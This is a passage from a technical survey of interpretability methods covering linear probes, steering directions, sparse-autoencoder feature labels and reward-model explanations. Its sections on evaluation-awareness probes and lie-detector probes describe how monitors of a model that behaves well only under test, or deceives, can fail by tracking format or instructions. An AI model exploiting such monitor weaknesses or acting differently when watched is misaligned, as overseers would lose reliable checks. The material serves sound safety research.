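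Increasing the regularization strength λ first lowered the patching error in Llama and then raised it, and the researchers chose the λ with the lowest error. The ridge probe's result of 7.1 therefore depends on the interventions, although the researchers used them only to choose among about a dozen probes fitted to birth years alone. DAS has a larger advantage because its training minimizes the patching error directly, and such training can also use paths through the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The derivation gives a reason to distrust the direction of an unregularized probe, but it doesn't guarantee that a regularized one finds what the model uses. It also covers only probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes in practice sort inputs into classes.

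### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

More data would shrink the chance covariances, but an accurate probe could still point away from the direction in which the property changes the activation. Suppose one number in the activation is the property's signal plus some noise, and another is only that same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Its weights are (1, −1), so a researcher who steers along them also changes the second number, which the signal doesn't affect.

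Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and sentiment. They built a series of directions ranging from ones that correct for how activations vary within each class, as the subtraction above does, to the plain difference between the two classes' average activations. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength for each so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, steering favored directions closer to the plain difference than probing did.

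The size of the gap depends on the behavior. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behavior and the one that best controls it. The angle was near 0° for answer format and about 83° for hallucination, where the model invents answers about things that don't exist. An engineer who steered format successfully with a probe's direction would therefore have no reason to expect the method to work for hallucination.

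### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can also be partly causal, meaning that some of what it reads affects the model's output and the rest affects only the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined such a probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false, and the probe predicted whether each statement was actually true. They used an SAE with 16,384 features to divide the activation into parts they could ablate separately.

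They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and then again by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature's strength would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, and the overlap stayed near 12% for shorter and longer lists.

The researchers then ablated features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. The probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than the shared features did, which suggests that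 they mainly affect the probe rather than the model's answer.

The shared features had a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the output. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. But the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the shared features' effect. The flips also didn't make the model more honest. Of the 90 answers that changed among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

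Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses some of the information this probe reads. But it would have been a mistake to assume that the features best aligned with the probe's weights were responsible. Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active, and a feature that is nearly always off contributes almost nothing to the score however well it aligns. The quiet direction in the worked example likewise had a large weight but a tiny contribution. Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both alignment and strength, without using the model's output, and ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers. They tested only one model at one layer. Their comparison doesn't require labels for the features, so it avoids the separate problems that labels raise.

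### Causes that a probe reads poorly

In the image model that counts shapes, some middle-layer activations affected the answer even though probes read the count from them poorly. Huang and Chang used a picture with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. They patched these activations from one picture into the other at the location of the shape that appears in both, and the model's answer followed the picture that the activation came from, in both directions.

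The activation at a single shape must therefore carry some information about the total. In a test with more shapes, the original picture had three and the copy had one, and patching the remaining shape's activation raised the answer from one to two but never to three. The activation seems to carry enough information to move the count in the right direction but not enough to determine it exactly. This may be why the probe missed the information, since it was scored on exact counts. Huang and Chang used only linear probes, so the information could also have been there in a form that linear probes can't read.

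Researchers often study the layer where their probe is most accurate. For the shapes in this model, that would be one of the final layers, where patching no longer changes the answer. Jiang found a similar mismatch in pretrained language models. The probe was most accurate several layers after the layer where ablating its direction did the most damage.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which components of language models contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token. Ablating components that contribute only to the token changed the token in at least 92% of cases and barely changed the probe's score. Ablating components that contribute only to the probe lowered its score for most properties. The separation was weakest for truthfulness, where the probe depended more on components that also affect the output, much as it did in Gemma.

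### Safety probes that track format or wording

A probe can also be mislabeled, like the "honesty" feature that might represent formality. This matters for probes meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, because a model that recognizes tests might behave well only during them. Researchers usually fit such probes to benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. Many benchmark questions follow a rigid template with lettered options, so the probe might detect layout instead.

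In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's layout from its context (test or real request) in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova first fitted a standard probe to questions from three benchmarks and to user messages of matching length. The tests added the two missing combinations, real requests in a test's layout and tests in a casual layout. Another language model produced the first by rewriting user messages as benchmark-style questions, and the second used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova trained a second, paired probe on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

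| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark dialogue, casual layout | 0% | 100% |
| User messages, casual layout | 0% | 0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the layout in every group. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, which rules out formality as the explanation. Some rewritten questions accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share that the probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%. The results were similar at every layer Devbunova reported.

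*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the paired probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. The paired probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognize each prompt's source, for example by separating anything that began as a user message from everything else. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although researchers wrote those prompts to test models. Devbunova did not edit activations either, so the study does not show whether the model uses any such signal.

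*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a later probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. The probe therefore can't be relying on layout. It could still be detecting words such as "benchmark", which often appear when a model is being tested, rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

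Crossing layout with context, as Devbunova did, can separate their effects when statistical correction cannot. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, fitted a probe that identified three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a different benchmark. When they subtracted everything in the activations that the source, number of options and response length could predict, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But because each reasoning type had its own source, subtracting the effect of source also subtracted the effect of reasoning type, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types. Their steering test is better evidence, since the probe-related directions did no better than random ones.

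### Lie detectors and the answer the model is supposed to give

Probes for lying have a similar weakness, because honest answers in their training data usually share other traits. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B with data that separated truth from three of these traits. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it.

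They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks answers backwards. On the bracket test, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 except one that ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. A probe trained on about 130,000 responses scored 0.03, although it had scored 0.91 when the model played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

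Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give false answers, so that following instructions no longer correlated with giving true answers. The probe scored 1.0 on the bracket test, which its training was designed to ensure. It also scored 0.98 when true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction, a situation its training did not include. Other confounders probably remain. In a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three separation tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on that role-play test.

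*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), however, presents evidence that deception probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie. It found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5%. The same figures would arise if the probes detected the instruction itself, as the bracket test suggests. In a paper on evidence for misalignment, Joshi and colleagues report that deception probes often raise false alarms when a model is being sarcastic, translating a deceptive line or reciting one as an actor, none of which involves an intention to deceive.

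The confusion can also make a model look as if it has lost track of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe fitted only to ally conversations could be reading either one. On rival conversations, the probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the model should give and 0.006 for the true bit. Someone who saw only the second figure could take it as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

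A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. Separating the two labels may not account for all of the improvement, because this probe also had about twice as many training examples, but its success shows that the activations still contained the true bit. However, the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu did not test whether the model used that copy when it lied.

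## When a sparse autoencoder feature is active and what it does

Naming an SAE feature carries the same risk as naming what a probe detects, because the passages that activate the feature may share wording or format as well as a topic.

### Two causal claims in one label

A feature label such as "questions about poisons" combines two causal claims. The upstream claim is that the named concept, here a question about poisons, activates the feature. The downstream claim is that the feature makes the model act on that concept, for instance by refusing to answer.

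Either claim can be true without the other, because an SAE uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write it back. In the simplest design:

z = max(0, e·h + c)

contribution to the activation = z f

Here h is the activation, e is the list of weights that detects the feature, c is a constant, z is the feature's strength, and f is its direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call these two steps reading and writing. The upstream claim is about which inputs make e·h large, and the downstream claim is about how later layers respond to f, so each needs its own intervention to test it.

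| Claim | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | Result if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Whether the question is about poison | The wording and tone, as far as possible | The feature's strength changes |
| Downstream | The feature's strength | The question | The model's response changes |

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a feature's direction can be used to steer a network toward a concept for which the feature is never active. Bal trained SAEs on a tiny network whose concepts were known, then matched each concept to the feature with the closest direction. The network had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions. Since a feature's strength can't be negative, a feature pointing toward the first concept is never active for the second, and ablating it there does nothing. But subtracting its direction still steers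 the network toward the second concept. An engineer could therefore use the feature to control that concept but not to monitor it, the reverse of the unread copy B.

### How researchers write and score labels

After a language model labels a feature from the passages where it is most strongly active, researchers can also score the label automatically. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second model receives the label and new passages, then predicts where the feature will be active. The score has three common versions.

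| Score | What the second model predicts | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The feature's strength on each token | Correlation, from −1 to 1 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Whether selected tokens within a passage activate it | AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these scores with human ratings of the same labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Researchers have traditionally run simulation only on passages that activate the feature, so a label can be far too broad without losing points.

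All three scores measure predictive fidelity, but to the feature's strength rather than the model's behavior. Nobody removes the poison from a passage while keeping words such as "toxic", so the upstream claim goes untested. The downstream claim does too, because nobody edits the feature. The second model may not need the label to predict well, so *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a scorer trained with the explanation left blank to measure how accurate predictions can be without it.

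### GPT-4's labels for neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early audit of automatic labels. The labels were for neurons, which are single numbers inside a model's MLPs, rather than for SAE features. Researchers had used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and scored the labels by simulation. Only about 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or higher, and the audit tested 300 of these.

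For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. On average, 64% of these phrases activated the neuron (precision). In a sample of text that activated the neuron, 50% fit the label (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

High simulation scores can coexist with such errors because the scoring used only ten passages for each neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score reveals this only if "2001" turns up in the sample. If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the chance that none of the five random passages does is

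(1 − p)⁵

When p is 0.1%, this is 99.5%, so the half-wrong label almost always gets a perfect score. The calculation ignores the top five passages, some of which might mention both years. A test that draws its examples from the label would use "2001" in half of its examples and measure a precision of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues then tested the downstream claim by patching. For example, if certain neurons carry the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The tasks they tested included comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. Neurons chosen by their labels generally had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, though number labels were a partial exception. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons mediated the concepts in their labels. Neurons chosen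 by how closely their measured activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained neurons that carried these concepts, but GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify them. No single neuron changed an answer by itself, so neurons may also be too small a unit for this kind of claim.

SAEs were meant to help with this, since their features should mix fewer concepts than neurons do, but the labels still often fail. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five sentences that should activate a feature according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five, by any margin. It failed if the feature stayed off for all ten sentences. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, labels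 written from the passages that activated them most passed about 57% of the time.

### Features that seem to detect reasoning

A label that passes this input test may still name the wrong cause, because sentences about a concept usually contain its typical words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) separated the concept from the words for features that other researchers would have called reasoning features.

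They began with the usual selection by contrast. They ran two kinds of text through six open models: passages of step-by-step reasoning, including solutions to hard mathematics problems, and general web text. For each feature they took the highest strength in each passage, then computed a standardized difference:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on web text) / spread of the strengths

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The study kept the 100 features with the largest d, and their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. A feature could make this list because it detects reasoning, but also because it detects mathematical vocabulary or a word such as "wait".

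To test the second possibility, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each feature was strongest and inserted a few of them into web text, for example by putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases through the passage. They report that this raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%.

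These figures include small effects. Ma and colleagues counted a feature if d between the edited and original web text reached 0.2 with the most effective way of inserting tokens, and taking the best of several attempts makes it easier to find a small effect by luck. Large effects were less common, occurring for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, which used Gemma 3 models and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, but for only 1% to 8% in the older Gemma 2.

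The candidates that did not respond to inserted tokens might still have been reasoning features. Ma and colleagues gave 248 of them to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which guessed what each feature detected and looked for counterexamples to the reasoning label. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning passages. It also reworded reasoning passages, keeping the argument, until the feature's activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to a formal style, such as "We are given".

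The result of zero out of 248 may partly reflect how hard the test is. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and with that many attempts it might also find them for features that most researchers would accept. Running the same search on features with simple, well-supported labels would show how often this happens.

### Why a sparsity penalty favors a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction. The other is the content of the reasoning, which differs from passage to passage and is spread over many directions. Suppose also that the SAE has a feature for every one of these directions, all at right angles. For a direction along which the activation has size a, the SAE chooses the strength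 z that minimizes

(a − z)² + λz

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty for using the feature, with λ setting its weight. If z is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives z = a − λ/2, and since z can't be negative, the solution is

z = max(a − λ/2, 0)

The penalty thus subtracts the same amount from every direction and removes any direction that was smaller than that amount. (If the activation points the opposite way along a direction, the same rule applies to its size.)

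In an example with λ = 1, the cue has size 2. The content also has a total size of 2, but it is spread at random over 100 directions. These directions are at right angles, so the total is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes, and the content along each direction has a typical size of 2/√100 = 0.2.

| | Typical size in one direction | After subtracting 0.5 | Share of squared size kept |
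|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, one direction | 2 | 1.5 | 56% |
| Content, 100 directions | 0.2 | 0, except in about one direction | 0.2% |

The two parts are equally large in the activation, but only the cue appears in the features. A researcher who compares reasoning text with web text will find the cue feature and may label it a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty.

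The argument assumes the content is random variation. If all instances of backtracking, for example, shared a direction regardless of their wording, that direction would survive as easily as the cue. The experiments are meant partly to find out whether reasoning has such directions, so the mathematics can explain why the features are missing but can't predict that they will be.

### Whether the definition of a reasoning feature is fair

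Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning text, to stay off when other text contains the typical phrases without the reasoning, and to stay on when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. They call this definition intentionally strict. Whether it is fair depends on the feature's label. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a lexical feature "need not survive word substitution", so a feature labeled "phrases that open a plan" should turn off when a paraphrase removes those phrases. But labeling the same feature "reasoning" implies that it will stay active, so the paraphrase test is fair for that label.

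The definition is harder to defend as a test of whether SAEs represent reasoning at all. A model might use separate features for deduction, planning and backtracking, or spread each of them over many features, and in either case every individual feature would fail the test. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many features.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives some evidence that part of the difficulty comes from the unit of text an SAE works on. Backtracking is a relation between sentences, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation at one token. The paper compares token-level SAEs with SAEs that work on whole chunks of text, using passages rewritten to keep a reasoning relation but remove its verbal cues. A backtracking feature from one of the chunk-level SAEs detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while features from two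 token-level SAEs detected under 5%. A feature can therefore be partly stable under paraphrase, although 66% is well short of the reliability the strict definition requires.

A feature that only detects "wait" may still affect reasoning. Amplifying it could make the model write "wait", and seeing that word in the text might then lead the model to recheck its work. Ma and colleagues warn that such an effect wouldn't mean the feature represents backtracking. They steered Gemma 3 with the top three candidate features, adding each direction at twice its highest observed strength, and none improved accuracy. One lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That feature clearly affected the output, but a push that strong might disrupt any task, so interpreting the drop would require a comparison with a random direction of the same length.

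### Labels based on what a feature does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose writing labels from a feature's effects as well as its inputs. Their first method needs no input text. It passes the feature's direction through the step that turns the model's last activation into token scores, and lists the tokens that the direction promotes or suppresses most. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a label, which they call output-centric.

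The researchers pair the input test described earlier with an output test, in which they amplify the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", then do the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model is given the label and the three sets of text and picks the set that fits the label, so guessing is right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, labels from top passages passed this test 49% of the time, those from promoted tokens 57%, and those from changed tokens 55%. Labels from top passages did better on the input test. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best, with about two-thirds of labels passing each test, although the best way to combine them differed between the tests.

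One feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only one of these facts would be a poor guide either to steering, which depends on the words the feature promotes, or to monitoring, which depends on the text that activates it.

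Gur-Arieh and colleagues also took 100 Gemma-2-2B features whose labels passed both tests and compared each feature's label from top passages with its label from promoted tokens.

| How the two labels relate | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
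| They have no clear relation | 13% |

The first group is the best case for SAE labels, since one description covers both what activates the feature and what it promotes. The last group suggests that the tests are easy to pass, because two unrelated descriptions of one feature can both pass. Neither test uses rewrites that separate a concept from its usual wording, so even the labels in the first group might fail a search like the one Ma and colleagues ran.

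### Interpretability scores and usefulness for steering

If labels usually captured both when a feature is active and what it does, SAEs with better label scores should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how accurately a language model could use the labels to predict which passages activate the features. To score steering, they amplified features and had a language model rate how well the resulting text expressed the intended concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was.

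Kendall's tau between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.298, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Two SAEs chosen at random would be in the same order on both scores about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features in each SAE can't steer the model. They amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and then steered only with the features that changed it most. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average steering score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.14 to 0.29 in Gemma-2-9B. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so the gains are somewhat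 larger than they would be for a group chosen in advance.

Interpretability did not predict these gains (tau = −0.069). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best. But they compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the steering score afterward. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve in percentage terms, so more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection. All of these figures describe whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labeled feature steers better than a badly labeled one in the same SAE.

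### Choosing features by their effects

In two studies of individual features, those chosen for their effect on the model's output steered it better than those chosen for the text that activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens its direction promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the change in the model's writing when the feature is amplified. Features with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports the same advantage for reasoning strategies. Selecting features by their effect on token scores, rather than by their activity on reasoning keywords,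 identified features that controlled the strategy with 28% higher precision.

Liu and Deng selected features from the weights alone, looking for directions whose ten most promoted tokens were close variants of one word, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified, though the share depends on their thresholds. They then ablated 100 qualifying features per layer in each of two models, each on the prompt where it was strongest. They compared each feature with a non-qualifying one that was active at the same position and contributed an equally large update.

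In 88% to 100% of pairs, the qualifying feature had the larger effect on the score of its predicted token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for qualifying features and at most 0.13 for the others. Some effect is expected because these directions point toward the tokens they promote, although later layers could have canceled it and did not. The result supports the narrow downstream claim that the feature promotes a particular word where it is most active.

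For effects that pass through many later layers, researchers can estimate the result of an ablation from the gradient g, which records how the output would respond to a tiny change in each number of the activation:

predicted change = −z (f·g)

The estimate is large only if the feature is active and the output is sensitive to its direction. For a feature active at several tokens, the researcher adds up the terms across those tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares selecting features by this estimate with selecting them by association in four models. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only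 a quarter as large.

Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing their results, but the broader comparison agrees with it. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe looks worse than guessing because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature active only at earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues count as an error. The gradient describes only small changes, and for most features it became inaccurate when the researchers steered at five times the highest observed strength.

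All of these methods look for features with a large effect, but that effect can vary from one prompt to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in token scores. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. The effects were more orderly for features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, but even these usually varied along several directions.

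The effects were most scattered for features involved in operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. A feature that helps to copy would have scattered effects because the word it promotes depends on the prompt, so no list of promoted tokens can describe it. Its label would have to name the operation, and a researcher would test that label by changing the word to be copied and checking whether the effect of removing the feature changes to match.

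## What accompanies a high reward score and what raises it

A reward model is in one respect easier to explain than a chat model, because it outputs only a single number. But it can reward features that merely correlate with a good response, just as the person explaining it can mistake a correlate of a high score for a cause.

### Mistakes by a reward model and mistakes about one

A reward model is meant to score the quality of a response, but it may learn to score length instead if the better responses in its training data were usually longer. Retraining can correct that fault. If the model does score quality correctly, an engineer who sees that its highest-scoring responses are long may still report that it rewards length. Retraining based on this mistaken explanation would target the wrong attribute.

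Researchers documented faulty reward models before chatbots made reward models important. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons. The models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of the comparisons left out of training. The researchers then trained one robot to maximize each learned reward and another to maximize the true reward.

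| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance is negative behind the head, so the model scored a spoon there above one at the mouth. The robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under it, while the robot that fed the patient reliably scored only 124, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failure.

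Language models can produce the same error, because a comparison records which response is better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to answer certain prompts either well, using the word "AI", or poorly, without it. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They then tested the reward model on 1,000 new pairs with similar content, in which only one response contained "AI". The reward model scored that response higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the average score was 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. GPT-4.1 itself chose the response without the word in 79.4% of pairs of this kind.

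The same study contains a case where an explanation would be wrong even though its prediction would be right. Hahm and colleagues used other reward models, without the bias toward the keyword, to pick the best of several answers from the same language model. The more answers there were to choose from, the more often the chosen one contained "AI". The word accompanies high scores because the better answers contain it, but someone who looked only at the winning answers would conclude that these models reward the word itself.

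Several recent methods try to keep a reward model from learning a correlate. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute the score from one part of the model's representation and train the other part to carry no information about which response people prefer. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add training pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one attribute of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. They acknowledge that such rewrites only approximate a change in one attribute. Explaining a finished reward model involves the same difficulty.

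### Comparing averages, rewriting once and rewriting twice

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a reward model rewards polite openings. The obvious method is to sort a set of scored responses by whether they have one and compare the averages:

naive estimate = average score with the attribute − average score without it

This measures only an association, so if polite responses also contain fewer typos, the difference includes the effect of typos. The engineer's claim concerns a different quantity, the average treatment effect:

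effect = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are the same response with and without the attribute. A dataset contains only one of the two, so the other has to be a counterfactual rewrite.

A language model can rewrite a response to change one attribute, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing the reward scores of an original and its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the corrections. To avoid this, they rewrite the rewrite to restore the attribute's original value. They then compare the two rewrites, which both lack typos because both have been through the rewriter.

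Suppose a reward model gives a blunt response without typos a score of 0, adds 0.5 for a polite opening, and subtracts 2 if the response contains typos. A dataset has 100 polite responses, 20 of them with typos, and 100 blunt ones, 60 of them with typos. The polite responses average 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the blunt ones average −1.2. The naive estimate of the effect of a polite opening is the difference, 1.3, which is more than twice the true effect of 0.5. Now suppose a rewriter changes each opening as instructed and always fixes the typos.

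| Method | Estimate from polite originals | Estimate from blunt originals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 | 0.5 − (−1.2) = 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Two rewrites | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

When each response is compared with a single rewrite, the rewrite gains from having its typos fixed. This makes politeness look less valuable when the original is polite and the rewrite is blunt, and more valuable when the original is blunt and the rewrite is polite. These errors would cancel in the average if typos were equally common in polite and blunt responses, although the estimate for each group would still be wrong. Here, blunt responses have more typos, so the errors don't cancel.

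The full estimator handles the two groups separately. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that gives response y the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is one that removes it. The notation omits the prompt x for brevity.

if y has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all responses estimates the treatment effect. The average over responses that have the attribute estimates how much removing it lowers their reward score, and the average over responses that lack it estimates how much adding it raises theirs. These two effects can differ, so an engineer should decide which one matters before running the test.

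Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, A(w) + B(u), where w is 1 or 0 for the attribute and u stands for the features a rewriter may change by accident, such as typos. (A may also depend on features the rewriter never touches, such as the topic.) The other is that the rewriter leaves u with the same distribution whichever way it is changing the attribute. If u′ is the result of the first rewrite and u″ the result of the second, a response that had the attribute gives

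[A(1) + B(u″)] − [A(0) + B(u′)]

The two B terms have the same average, so they cancel and leave A(1) − A(0).

Either assumption can fail. A rewriter might polish the text a little more each time, which would make B(u″) larger than B(u′) on average. Or a reward model might reward politeness only in responses without typos, so that the score isn't a sum of separate parts. Comparing the two rewrites would then measure the effect of politeness in clean text, which is larger than its effect in the original responses. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer but don't guarantee that a particular rewriter will.

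### Tests of the double rewrite

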